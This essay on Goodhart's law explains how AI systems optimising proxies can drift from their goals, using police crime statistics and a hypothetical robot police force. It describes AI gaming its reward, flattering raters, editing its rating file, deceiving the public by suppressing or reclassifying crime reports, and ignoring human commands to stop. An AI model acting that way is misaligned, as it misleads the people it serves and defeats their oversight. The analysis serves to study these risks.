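# How optimising a proxy could lead to catastrophic AI failure: Goodhart's law, the Robocop example and the misled king

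## What does it mean to optimise a proxy?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want, as schools use exam marks in place of learning. One argument for expecting a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this practice. According to this argument, a proxy stops tracking the goal behind it when someone optimises it hard enough, and AI systems optimise harder than people do. At some point the easiest way to raise the measure is to deceive whoever checks it. People may then fail to notice that anything is wrong, or notice too late to fix it, a state known as lock-in. Each of these claims could be false even if the ones before it are true.

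### Goals, proxies and pressure

In the 2000s, England's health service judged hospitals partly by how long patients waited in emergency departments, with a target of four hours. The true goal, meaning what people want whether or not anyone can measure it, was prompt and competent emergency care. The proxy was the share of patients who waited less than four hours. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe how some hospitals raised that share. They cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients outside in queues of ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey 69% of patients said they had been seen in that time.

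Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a process searches for whatever scores best on the proxy. A hospital under light pressure might hire a nurse or reorganise its reception desk, which would improve both the figure and the care. A hospital with the same measure, but whose managers fear for their jobs, will search more widely and may find ways to improve the figure without improving care, such as leaving patients in ambulances or hallways.

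Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. Goodharting means raising a proxy in ways that do not help the true goal or that damage it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe how a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people rely on it too heavily, and they trace this to several separate mechanisms.

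### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper). Central banks in several countries had set targets for quantities that moved steadily with inflation. Thomas and Uminsky report that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart generalised that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

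Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real relationships, which depend heavily on the institutions of their time. Financial institutions adapt fast because, as McIntyre (2000) notes, they can easily devise new types of asset. A limit on one kind of money therefore sends business into a kind the limit does not cover.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time and perhaps earlier. He argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the number, and the more it will then distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's remark covers only the loss of information, while Campbell's also covers the damage to the activity. An experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors according to how much schoolchildren's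 test scores rose, and the contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and did not think achievement tests worthless. They may indicate learning quite well while teachers aim at general competence, but they stop doing so when the purpose of teaching is to raise the score.

The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability. *Goodhart's Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, points out that the sentence concerned examination performance. A passage reproduced in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's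 Law)* refers to a 1792 proposal that examiners mark every answer with a number. Once institutions could measure attainment, they could set targets for it.

Goodhart described a tendency for measures to become unreliable under pressure, whereas Strathern's popular version says that every measure becomes unreliable once it is a target, which is surely an overstatement. The argument about AI doesn't need this stronger claim, provided someone can say how much pressure it takes and how far the measure then diverges from the goal.

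Nearly half a century later, Goodhart returned to the subject with a model in which one can calculate this. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can alter their own figures at a cost. Suppose the formula gives some item a positive weight *β*, and that inflating the item by an amount *a* costs a person *ca*²/2, where *c* sets how expensive faking is. The inflation adds *βa* to the person's score. Weighing this gain against the cost, the person's best choice is *a* = *β*/*c*, and the score then overstates the truth by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight quadruples the error, so people have most reason to fake the items on which the formula relies most. A statistician who knows the costs, as few people who set targets outside the model do, can subtract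 the expected inflation in advance and predict correctly again, although everyone still wastes effort on faking.

### One mechanism behind many cases

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for dead rats and later, when the corpses piled up, for tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the payments stopped, people released the farmed rats and the rat population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with this story and argues that one mechanism, which it calls proxy failure, underlies it and about two dozen other cases from economics, management, biology and elsewhere.

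Their scheme has a regulator with a goal, who rewards or selects agents according to a proxy.

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Rat corpses, then tails | Residents |
| Monetary policy | Government | Economic regulation | Financial assets | Traders and banks |
| Management | Corporation or manager | Profit, value of the firm | Performance indicators, quarterly returns | Employees |
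| Sexual selection | The choosing sex | A fit mate | A display, such as a peacock's tail | The displaying sex |

John and colleagues argue that whenever a regulator's feedback depends on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy and the goal apart. In their account, the two diverge only where nothing in the system counterbalances this pressure, and the divergence is often partial. Nobody has to intend it, since selection among peacocks can produce the same result as scheming among rat catchers.

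Because the account is so broad, its notion of a goal is loose and its predictions are weak. A peahen has a goal only in the sense that biologists find it useful to describe her as if she had one, and John and colleagues concede that the goal is hard to define at all in academia or markets. Other forces may also cancel the pressure that the theory describes, so the theory alone predicts little about whether a particular proxy will fail. Its firmest contribution is the point that a proxy can fail without anyone intending it, which means that doubting a machine can scheme is no reason to trust its proxy.

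### How an AI system gets its target

Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, the measure is the target by definition. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the value of a formula that somebody chose. So Goodhart's law could in principle apply to any system trained this way. How much the formula differs from the true goal varies from case to case.

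Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system is in some situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new situation. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training tries to make the policy's expected return as large as possible, that is, the average over many attempts of

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. After a batch of attempts the training algorithm changes the parameters so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. Whatever the designers left out of the reward has no effect on this calculation. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each tidy room and loses nothing for broken crockery, a policy that breaks crockery scores as well as one that does not.

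In a board game, designers can reward a win. Most tasks are harder to reward, so *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating the reward as a proxy for the objective rather than its definition. When the task is to write a computer program, developers can reward passing a set of tests, but a program may pass them all and still fail its users. For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be no such test, so developers turn to human ratings.

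People see pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual design it gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to choose either, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices. The reward model can then score answers in place of the raters, covering far more than they could read. Reinforcement learning uses these scores to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

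Errors can enter at every stage. A patient who asks a medical question wants an answer that is true and useful. The rater records how good the answer looked in the time available, and may favour a confident or flattering one without noticing. The system can then learn to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The reward model only estimates what raters would choose, from a limited sample. Karwowski and colleagues point out that training moves the system's answers away from that sample, so a reward that was accurate on the original data may still produce bad behaviour. An overseer, meaning the person, institution or system that judges an AI's work and can correct it, will miss some of the same errors if it consults the same ratings.

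### Bad measures, reward hacking and Goodharting

Some measures are poor proxies even before anyone tries to optimise or game them. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, whose work Thomas and Uminsky describe, looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies ranked high, which makes no medical sense. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a particular billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot.

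Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A system can do this without first going through a period of useful behaviour. In a reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading players of the board game Go, the computer player learned to pass forever if passing was an allowed move.

Goodharting in the strict sense is a kind of reward hacking in which pursuing the proxy at first improves results on the true goal, then makes them worse beyond some threshold. Karwowski and colleagues looked for it in small artificial worlds, such as grids that a simulated agent must cross. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get proxies that were closer to the true reward or further from it. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the true reward along the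 way. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward finished below the best level it had reached. This suggests that Goodharting is neither rare nor inevitable, but the figure comes from toy worlds with randomly drawn rewards and doesn't estimate a real system's chance of failure.

Strict Goodharting is also the hardest of these failures to catch by testing, because the early results are good, whereas a bad measure or a crude hack tends to give poor results from the beginning. A developer who sees true performance rise along with the proxy gains confidence in the measure, but that evidence comes only from the range where the measure works.

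### Training on a proxy and aiming at it

An AI system can optimise a proxy without wanting a high reward. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scored well more frequent, and several different dispositions could produce that behaviour. An assistant trained on approval ratings, for example, might have become disposed to help people, or it might have picked up habits that raters happened to like, such as agreeing and apologising. It might also choose its answers because they will raise the rating, and only in that case has it taken the proxy as its own aim. These assistants could look alike on ordinary questions but would differ if they gained access to the file that stores their ratings. An assistant that aims at the rating would have a reason to edit the file, while one that only has agreeable habits would have no particular use for it.

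People differ in the same way. One manager pursues high scores on a customer survey while knowing that satisfaction is something else, while another comes to treat the score as satisfaction itself, which management researchers call surrogation. The contractors in Texarkana went further and defended this substitution, arguing that their agreed goal was simply a higher score on that one test.

For AI, the distinction affects how much we can conclude from evidence. A system that games its tests has learned behaviour that training rewarded. That is a problem in itself, but it does not establish that the system aims at reward. The claim that proxies drift from their intended goals under optimisation pressure does not require such an aim. Claims about power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping influence because it helps with many different goals, depend much more on systems pursuing aims of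 their own, and doing so in situations their training never covered.

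## What would a robot police force told to lower the crime rate do?

Suppose a city hands its policing to robots controlled by a single AI system. The city wants its residents to be safe, but safety is hard to measure, so the developers train the system with a reward that rises as the number of crimes in the police records falls. The robots patrol the streets, answer emergency calls, take victims' statements and write the crime reports, so the system produces the figure the city uses to judge it.

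The Robocop example takes only its nickname from the 1987 film about a cyborg policeman. The system could learn behaviour that no resident would call policing even if it were not malicious and understood what the city meant.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a similar example. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder ones behind them, such as reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. He predicts that law enforcement will drive down complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Eventually, he thinks, it will do this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. This forecast is part of a wider scenario in which many institutions go wrong in the same way, and he offers no data on policing. But human police forces have worked under similar pressure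 for decades, so his forecast can be compared with their record.

### From preventing crime to hiding it

*Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) describes seven stages in producing a crime statistic. Something happens that could count as a crime, somebody notices it, and somebody tells the police. The police decide whether it was a crime and how to describe it, a superior may review the description, and the police then pick a statistical category. Finally, they publish the total. Ideally, only the first stage would change the published number, but a force can lower it at any of the other six.

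The robots' options range from honest to deceptive. The honest one is to prevent crime, perhaps by patrolling where burglars are active or helping residents fit better locks. They could also deter reporting without falsifying anything, for example by keeping callers waiting for an hour or questioning victims so suspiciously that they never call again. Going further, they could reclassify offences, so that a robbery becomes a lost wallet, and suppress complaints by cancelling records or pressing victims to withdraw. At the extreme, they could hide their failures from the public, perhaps by withholding the call logs that would let a journalist compare emergency calls with recorded crimes.

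As the force moves on to later methods, it depends more on people not finding out. Inspecting new locks wouldn't change the crime figures, but a force that cancels complaints may lose its gains as soon as somebody telephones the victims. Hiding failures raises the reward indirectly, by letting the force keep using its other methods. A real system wouldn't have to follow this order, and might start with whichever method was easiest.

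### What the count cannot distinguish

The recorded crime count is the number of offences multiplied by the share that victims report and the share of those reports that the police record. Some invented figures show how much each factor can change the count.

| Situation | Offences | Share reported | Share recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 540 |
| Robots prevent a tenth of crime | 900 | 60% | 90% | 486 |
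| Robots record fewer of the reports | 1,000 | 60% | 81% | 486 |
| Reporting halves | 1,000 | 30% | 90% | 270 |
| Reporting halves and crime rises by a tenth | 1,100 | 30% | 90% | 297 |
| Robots prevent a tenth of crime and victims report more | 900 | 70% | 90% | 567 |

If the robots prevent a tenth of all crime, the number of recorded crimes falls from 540 to 486. It falls just as far if they prevent nothing but record 81% of reports instead of 90%. If reporting halves, the number drops to 270, and to match that honestly the robots would have to prevent half of all crime. If reporting halves and crime rises by a tenth, the number is 297, so the city sees a 45% improvement even though its residents are less safe.

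The measure can also penalise good work. Suppose the robots prevent a tenth of crime and treat victims so well that 70% of them come forward. The count rises to 567, so training would penalise the robots. Ramsey Clark, a former US attorney general whom Seidman and Couzens quote, made the same point about human officers, saying that better police learn about more of the crimes people commit.

The share of crimes that people report can usually change a lot. A national study in the United States in the 1960s found that victims did not report about a third of robberies and two thirds of burglaries. Murders are harder to keep out of the records because they leave a body or a missing person, so a city that rewarded a low murder count would leave its robots fewer ways to cheat.

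### Less crime at the cost of liberty

The robots could also fail even if the count stayed accurate and crime really fell. They might impose a curfew at dusk, put cameras in every home, and detain anyone a statistical model rated likely to offend. Fewer people would suffer burglaries and assaults, but the city also wanted liberty, privacy and fair treatment, and the reward includes none of these. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that in their model, optimising a single incomplete proxy forever reliably leaves people worse off than at the start.

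Better records would not help here. If the city made it impossible to falsify the count, the robots could lower it only by reducing crime, and the harshest methods might be the fastest. Preventing falsification could therefore make the robots more likely to use oppressive methods.

Changing the target may not help either. Donald Campbell (2011, a reprint of a 1976 paper) describes American police departments whose superiors judged them by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, he reports that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. These confessions raised the clearance rate, and the police presumably stopped looking for whoever had done the other break-ins.

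### The forty-nine-dollar thefts

Richard Nixon, running for president in 1968, proposed making Washington, D.C. a model city for law enforcement. Jerry Wilson became the city's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their districts. The headline figure was the FBI's Crime Index, which added up seven types of offence. Thefts counted only if the property was worth $50 or more, so an officer could keep a theft out of the index by valuing the stolen goods at $49. Index crimes in the city fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970.

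Patrick Collins, a newspaper reporter, found thefts that officers had valued at about $49, though insurers had paid some of the victims several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuing missing property had always been guesswork. Seidman and Couzens tested whether the guesses had changed by comparing the monthly numbers of thefts above and below $50 before and after Wilson took over. Before, the two numbers rose and fell together, with about 1.2 extra thefts below $50 for each extra theft above it. Afterwards the figure was 0.3, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. In other large cities, inflation was gradually raising the share of thefts worth over $50. Washington's share had also been rising, but it broke sharply from that trend in 1970.

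The police attributed the pattern to Wilson's abolition of station complaint books, where officers used to note petty thefts that never reached the central statistics. Without the books, these small thefts would be added to the total. Seidman and Couzens removed all thefts under $5 and found almost the same pattern. They also found weaker signs of downgrading in the burglary figures. Their test was inconclusive for robbery, where the victim is a witness who may care how the police describe the crime.

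They acknowledge that one of the standard checks on their regressions gave unacceptable results, so the test makes their findings look more certain than they are. The city had also expanded its police force from 2,958 officers to 5,100 and greatly enlarged its drug treatment programme, and either change could have reduced real crime. They therefore conclude only that downgrading accounts for at least part of the fall. Campbell, citing an earlier version of their work among other evidence, says the main effect of Nixon's crackdown was to corrupt the figures, which is a stronger claim than their data can support.

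Outside auditors then checked 440 thefts that officers had valued at between $35 and $65. The auditors had doubted that officers would risk downgrading thefts, since a victim could request a copy of the report for an insurance claim. They found 74 errors, of which 64 made the theft look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. Ordinary carelessness should have produced a more even split. But the audit covered almost none of the period before Wilson's appointment, so it cannot show that he caused the bias.

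Some other cities showed the same pattern as Washington, though it may not have been typical. Seidman and Couzens looked more casually at 29 other cities. Baltimore's figures were similar, and a local newspaper had reported patrolmen's claims that commanders ordered them to downgrade crimes. Philadelphia's figures jumped, perhaps because police there had long understated crime and then stopped. Of the remaining 27 cities, five resembled Washington. The true number may be higher, because the method could miss faking that went on at a steady rate throughout. In 1973 the FBI began to count all thefts regardless of value. This removed the reason to record a theft as worth $49, but it also gave the theft of a 15-cent candy bar the same weight in the index as a murder.

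### One crime in five

In England and Wales, the problem was mostly that police failed to record crimes at all. *Crime Recording* (2014) describes the most extensive check of crime records that Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police, had yet carried out. Inspectors checked whether forces had recorded a sample of 6,880 reported crimes from all 43 forces. Forces had failed to record 19% of them, equivalent to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rapes. Reclassification was rare by comparison, as forces had put 96% of recorded crimes in the right category.

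A poor recording rate creates a false fall in crime only while the rate is getting worse. If a force's rate dropped from 90% to the 81% in the table above, the force would appear to have prevented a tenth of crime. A force that had always recorded 81% would have too low a count every year, but the count would still show the trend correctly.

Some forces were working to a target. In one, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff that burglary and robbery numbers were too high, and told them to investigate reports before recording them as crimes. In another case, attackers punched and kicked a young woman and took her new trainers and house keys. The first officer recorded a robbery, but a later one decided the shoes had probably fallen off and changed the record to an assault.

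There is disagreement about how far pressure explains the missing fifth. Earlier in 2014, a parliamentary committee had concluded that targets based on recorded crime create perverse incentives to misrecord it, and called the evidence incontrovertible. HMIC's inspectors wrote to 20 of the committee's witnesses who seemed to have direct evidence. Two replied, and neither could substantiate the claims. In an online survey, about a fifth of the respondents who made recording decisions said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime, but the respondents were self-selected. HMIC put most of the blame on poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Frontline staff in 34 of the 43 forces had received no basic training in recording crime.

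Both explanations can be true. A force that wants low figures has little reason to pay for training that would raise them, so the figures can stay low without anyone giving a dishonest order. In 2010 the home secretary abolished national targets for particular crimes and told the police that their mission was "to cut crime. No more, and no less", which is almost the same as the robots' instruction. HMIC found that recording, judged against a survey of victims, kept getting worse for some time afterwards, and that some middle managers still worked to targets they had set themselves.

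### Asking the victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people in about 35,000 households a year which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. The answers don't come from police records, so a force cannot lower the result by refusing to record crimes. In the Robocop city, an accurate survey would show crime rising from 1,000 offences to 1,100 while the police count fell from 540 to 297. The fall in the police count from 54% of the survey figure to 27% would be a warning that the count was missing more crime.

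Something similar happened in Britain. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reports that police figures and the survey had been diverging for a decade. Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that concern about the gap had grown in recent years, and that the lack of regular audits since 2007–08 had caused concern earlier. In January 2014 the authority withdrew its National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime. The survey kept the mark, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales, Year Ending December 2013* (2014). A year later, John Pullinger's *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2015) reported good progress on the 16 requirements for restoring the mark to the police figures.

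A gap of this kind can have several causes. Victims may have stopped reporting crimes, the police may have stopped recording them, or the two sources may cover different offences. HMIC had to examine a sample of individual reports to find that the fault was in recording.

The survey also showed that crime really was falling, even though the official count of it was unreliable. ACPO (2014), the association of chief police officers, pointed out that the survey's estimate had fallen by 10% in a year, to less than half its 1995 peak, while police-recorded crime fell by 3%. Someone who knew only about the missing reports might have wrongly concluded that the whole improvement was a fiction.

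Surveys also miss some problems. Even with 35,000 households, the British survey has no published results for individual forces, so one force could cheat without visibly changing the national figure. A survey of victims would also not reveal the robots' curfew, because it would correctly show that crime had fallen.

### From officers to robots

Evidence from human police forces supports one part of the Robocop example well. When superiors judge a force by a number that the force itself produces, some of the improvement may come from how officers produce the number. This can happen without central direction. Reporters at the *Washington Post* looked into the theft valuations and concluded that headquarters had not ordered officers to manipulate them. The evidence doesn't show that every force cheats, or that cheating accounts for most of a fall in recorded crime. It also includes very little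 about the most extreme case, in which a force systematically deceives the public to protect its figures.

Much of what went wrong in England and Wales was ordinary incompetence, which an AI system might not share. It could apply the recording rules to every call without forgetting any at the end of a shift. Inspectors could also test it by feeding it thousands of invented complaints and checking what it records, which they cannot do with a sergeant.

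On the other hand, human forces include people who object. According to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*, James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, alleged that officers across the country manipulated crime figures, and says the force made him resign over it. A police force run as one system might have nobody inside it to object unless the city deliberately kept people there.

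How far up the ladder a system can go also depends on what it controls. Software that only plans patrol routes cannot reclassify a robbery, but police forces already use AI for more than planning patrols. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch says in its statement *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI* (2026) that AI rewrote crime reports for Victoria Police in Australia, and that the force waited months to tell the public. Liberty Investigates reports in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the head of the College of Policing, the standards body for police in England and Wales, told an interviewer the college was examining around 100 AI tools already in use. In *Digital, Data and Technology-Driven Police Reform, and the Problem of Hyperreality*, David Lydon (2025) worries that British forces will come to manage the dashboard instead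 of the crime, though his paper is a commentary and does not measure whether they do.

A tool that rewrites reports could change how serious an offence looks. It would come under the same pressure as the robots in the Robocop example if developers trained it to produce low crime figures, or if police chiefs kept buying whichever product was followed by a fall in those figures.

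## Why does a proxy drift away from its goal under pressure?

Recorded crime can fall without anyone becoming safer, for several unrelated reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. In the regressional case, part of a high score is luck. In the extremal case, a relationship that held for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. In the causal case, somebody changes the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial case, somebody with different aims exploits other people's reliance on the score. The regressional case usually just disappoints people, but the other three can leave them worse off than before.

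### Luck in the score

Suppose the police system tries ten patrol plans, each for a month in a different district, and the city then adopts the plan with the largest fall in recorded crime. Even though the robots record every crime correctly, part of each fall comes from the plan and part from luck, such as a rainy month or a burglar moving away. The winning plan is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky month.

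This is regressional Goodhart: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The simple model is

*M* = *G* + *X*

where *M* is the plan's score, *G* is its true benefit and *X* is luck that has nothing to do with the plan. To keep the arithmetic simple, let benefit and luck both average zero and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Then the expected benefit of a plan with score *M* is

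*M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*X*))

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. If benefit and luck vary equally, the expected benefit is half the score. One can see this without the formula, because two quantities with the same distribution will on average contribute equally to their total.

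The city could instead choose among more plans. Benefits are in standard deviations (the square root of the variance), so a plan with a benefit of 1 is better than about 84% of plans. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula, which gives 3.24 for a thousand draws. The scores contain luck as well as benefit, so their spread is √2 times that of the benefits. Multiplying these expected values by √2 gives the winner's average score, and half of that is its average true benefit.

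| Plans tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

The chosen plan's score is always twice its expected benefit to the city, so the gap widens as the search grows. But the city still gains from every extension of the search. Even a very poor measure helps. If luck has nine times the variance of benefit, the best of a thousand plans scores just over 10 and has a true benefit of just over 1. So this mechanism alone does not produce a disaster, at least with normally distributed errors. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns against optimising too hard.

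Whether this counts as Goodhart's law is debatable. Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, but here the relationship holds, since the expected benefit is half the score at every level. Manheim and Garrabrant include it because it affects every inexact measure.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of disappointment the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. In an example of theirs that the EA Forum reproduces, someone estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates will on average be 0.85, so whoever picks that option can expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. Choosing the option that looks best introduces this bias, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

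The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) confirms with recalculated figures. An option that is far better than the rest will be chosen even without a lucky error in its estimate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the result, not a bad choice. That is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, as in the patrol trials. When some are much less reliable than others, taking the highest estimate can be a bad choice too. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors of about $2. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates have errors of about $100. The highest estimate among the losing options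 will average about $96, and about nine times in ten it will be the highest of all ten.

Smith and Winkler propose marking down each estimate according to how unreliable it is. Someone who knew that options of this sort average −$5, with a standard deviation of $15, would cut the $96 estimate to about −$3, leave a $12 estimate almost unchanged, and so pick one of the good options. This method, known as Bayesian estimation, requires a sound view of what is plausible before seeing any estimates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the calculation is often infeasible and should be trusted only if the starting assumptions include the truth as a possibility. Arbital adds that a very wide search would also turn up options for which the correction is wrong.

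### Beyond the range of experience

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score produces conditions in which the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. An invented example shows how this differs from luck. Let *m* be the fall in recorded crime in tens of percentage points, and suppose residents' gain in safety is 10*m* − *m*². Recorded crime in the city has never fallen by more than 10 percentage points, which corresponds to *m* = 1 and a gain of 9. The curve is almost straight over that range, so planners reasonably conclude that each further fall of 10 percentage points will add another 9 points of safety.

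If recorded crime falls by 50%, they expect 45 points and get 25. If it falls by 100%, they expect 90 and get none, perhaps because the last few tenths of the fall came from a curfew, or from victims who gave up calling the police. Between 50% and 100%, each further fall in recorded crime makes residents less safe. Nothing in this example is random, so repeating the measurements within the familiar range would not have helped much.

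Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The planners' straight line is an example of what they call model insufficiency, in which one relationship holds throughout, but people have learned a simplified version that works only where they have data. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for, so the damage at a given reading jumps. A police force could see a similar change if residents kept reporting crimes up to some level of mistreatment and then stopped almost completely.

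Experiments on language models give some evidence that luck is not the only cause of the drift. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a reward model, and checked the results with a second model that stood in for true quality. As the reward model's score rose, the second model's score first rose and then fell. If independent, well-behaved noise had been the only problem, the second score would have kept rising too. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart, because training moves a model's answers away from the kind the reward model was trained on. They give the length of answers as an example. If longer answers were always better in the original data, a reward model may go on favouring length past the point where it helps. However, the fall in the second score does not by itself show that extremal Goodhart was the cause.

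*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) gives a geometric way to distinguish luck from extremal failure. At any moment, one small change to a system would raise the proxy fastest, and another would raise the true goal fastest. If the angle between these two directions is below 90 degrees, a small step towards a better proxy also helps the goal, though less efficiently than a direct step would. If the angle is above 90 degrees, the step harms the goal. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points. For the first ten passes through the data, the angle stayed below 90 degrees, and the network's predictions on new points improved along with its fit to the original ten. The angle then rose above 90 degrees, and the predictions on new points got worse while the fit kept improving.

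### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose a powerful AI maximises a score *U*, which its designers hoped would match people's true values, *V*. An option can have a high *U* because *V* is high, or because *U* greatly overrates it. Searching for high scores therefore also turns up errors, and a wider search finds more of them, including small loopholes that a weaker system would never have found.

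In the police case, the designers mistakenly chose a reward with no penalty for ignoring telephone calls. A force that only chooses patrol routes would never discover this error, but one that tries every possible way of running a call centre probably would.

The argument depends on four premises. The search must reach options with badly inflated scores. The inflation must differ between options, because an error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. It must also be large compared with the real advantage of the best options, or those would still score highest. Finally, the system must choose by these scores without fully correcting them.

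Even then, it follows only that the winner's score will be too high. This leads to harm only if the highest-scoring options are also bad. Scott Garrabrant pointed out that they need not be. If values and errors are normally distributed, essentially as in the patrol trials above, the option with the highest score is still the best bet and probably very good. Arbital accepts this, and says that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. As a hint, it gives the example of an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but filling the world with microscopic smiley faces would produce vastly more, with no happiness at all. The trouble arises when achieving the true goal gives a fairly high score but something worthless gives a much higher one. This resembles extremal Goodhart more than it resembles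 a lucky error in the score.

Designers could tell the AI to treat its score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and to be careful when it is unsure. Arbital argues that they must still define what the score estimates, and could get this wrong. Suppose they define human values as whatever human brains most strongly want. While the AI knows little about brains, it learns from people's objections. Later it scans a brain in detail, concludes that brains most strongly want heroin, and no longer treats shouts of "stop!" as information. The example is hypothetical and assumes that the definition is wrong and that nobody can revise it, but it shows that uncertainty protects people only while it lasts, and only where it covers the designers' actual mistakes.

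### Changing the count and not the crime

Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening on a proxy changes the relationship that made it useful. A family that chooses a district for its low crime count will, on average, end up somewhere safer, because choosing a district does not change how its count relates to safety. A police chief who lowers the count by keeping callers on hold does change that relationship, and the district becomes no safer. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella in the hope of making it rain.

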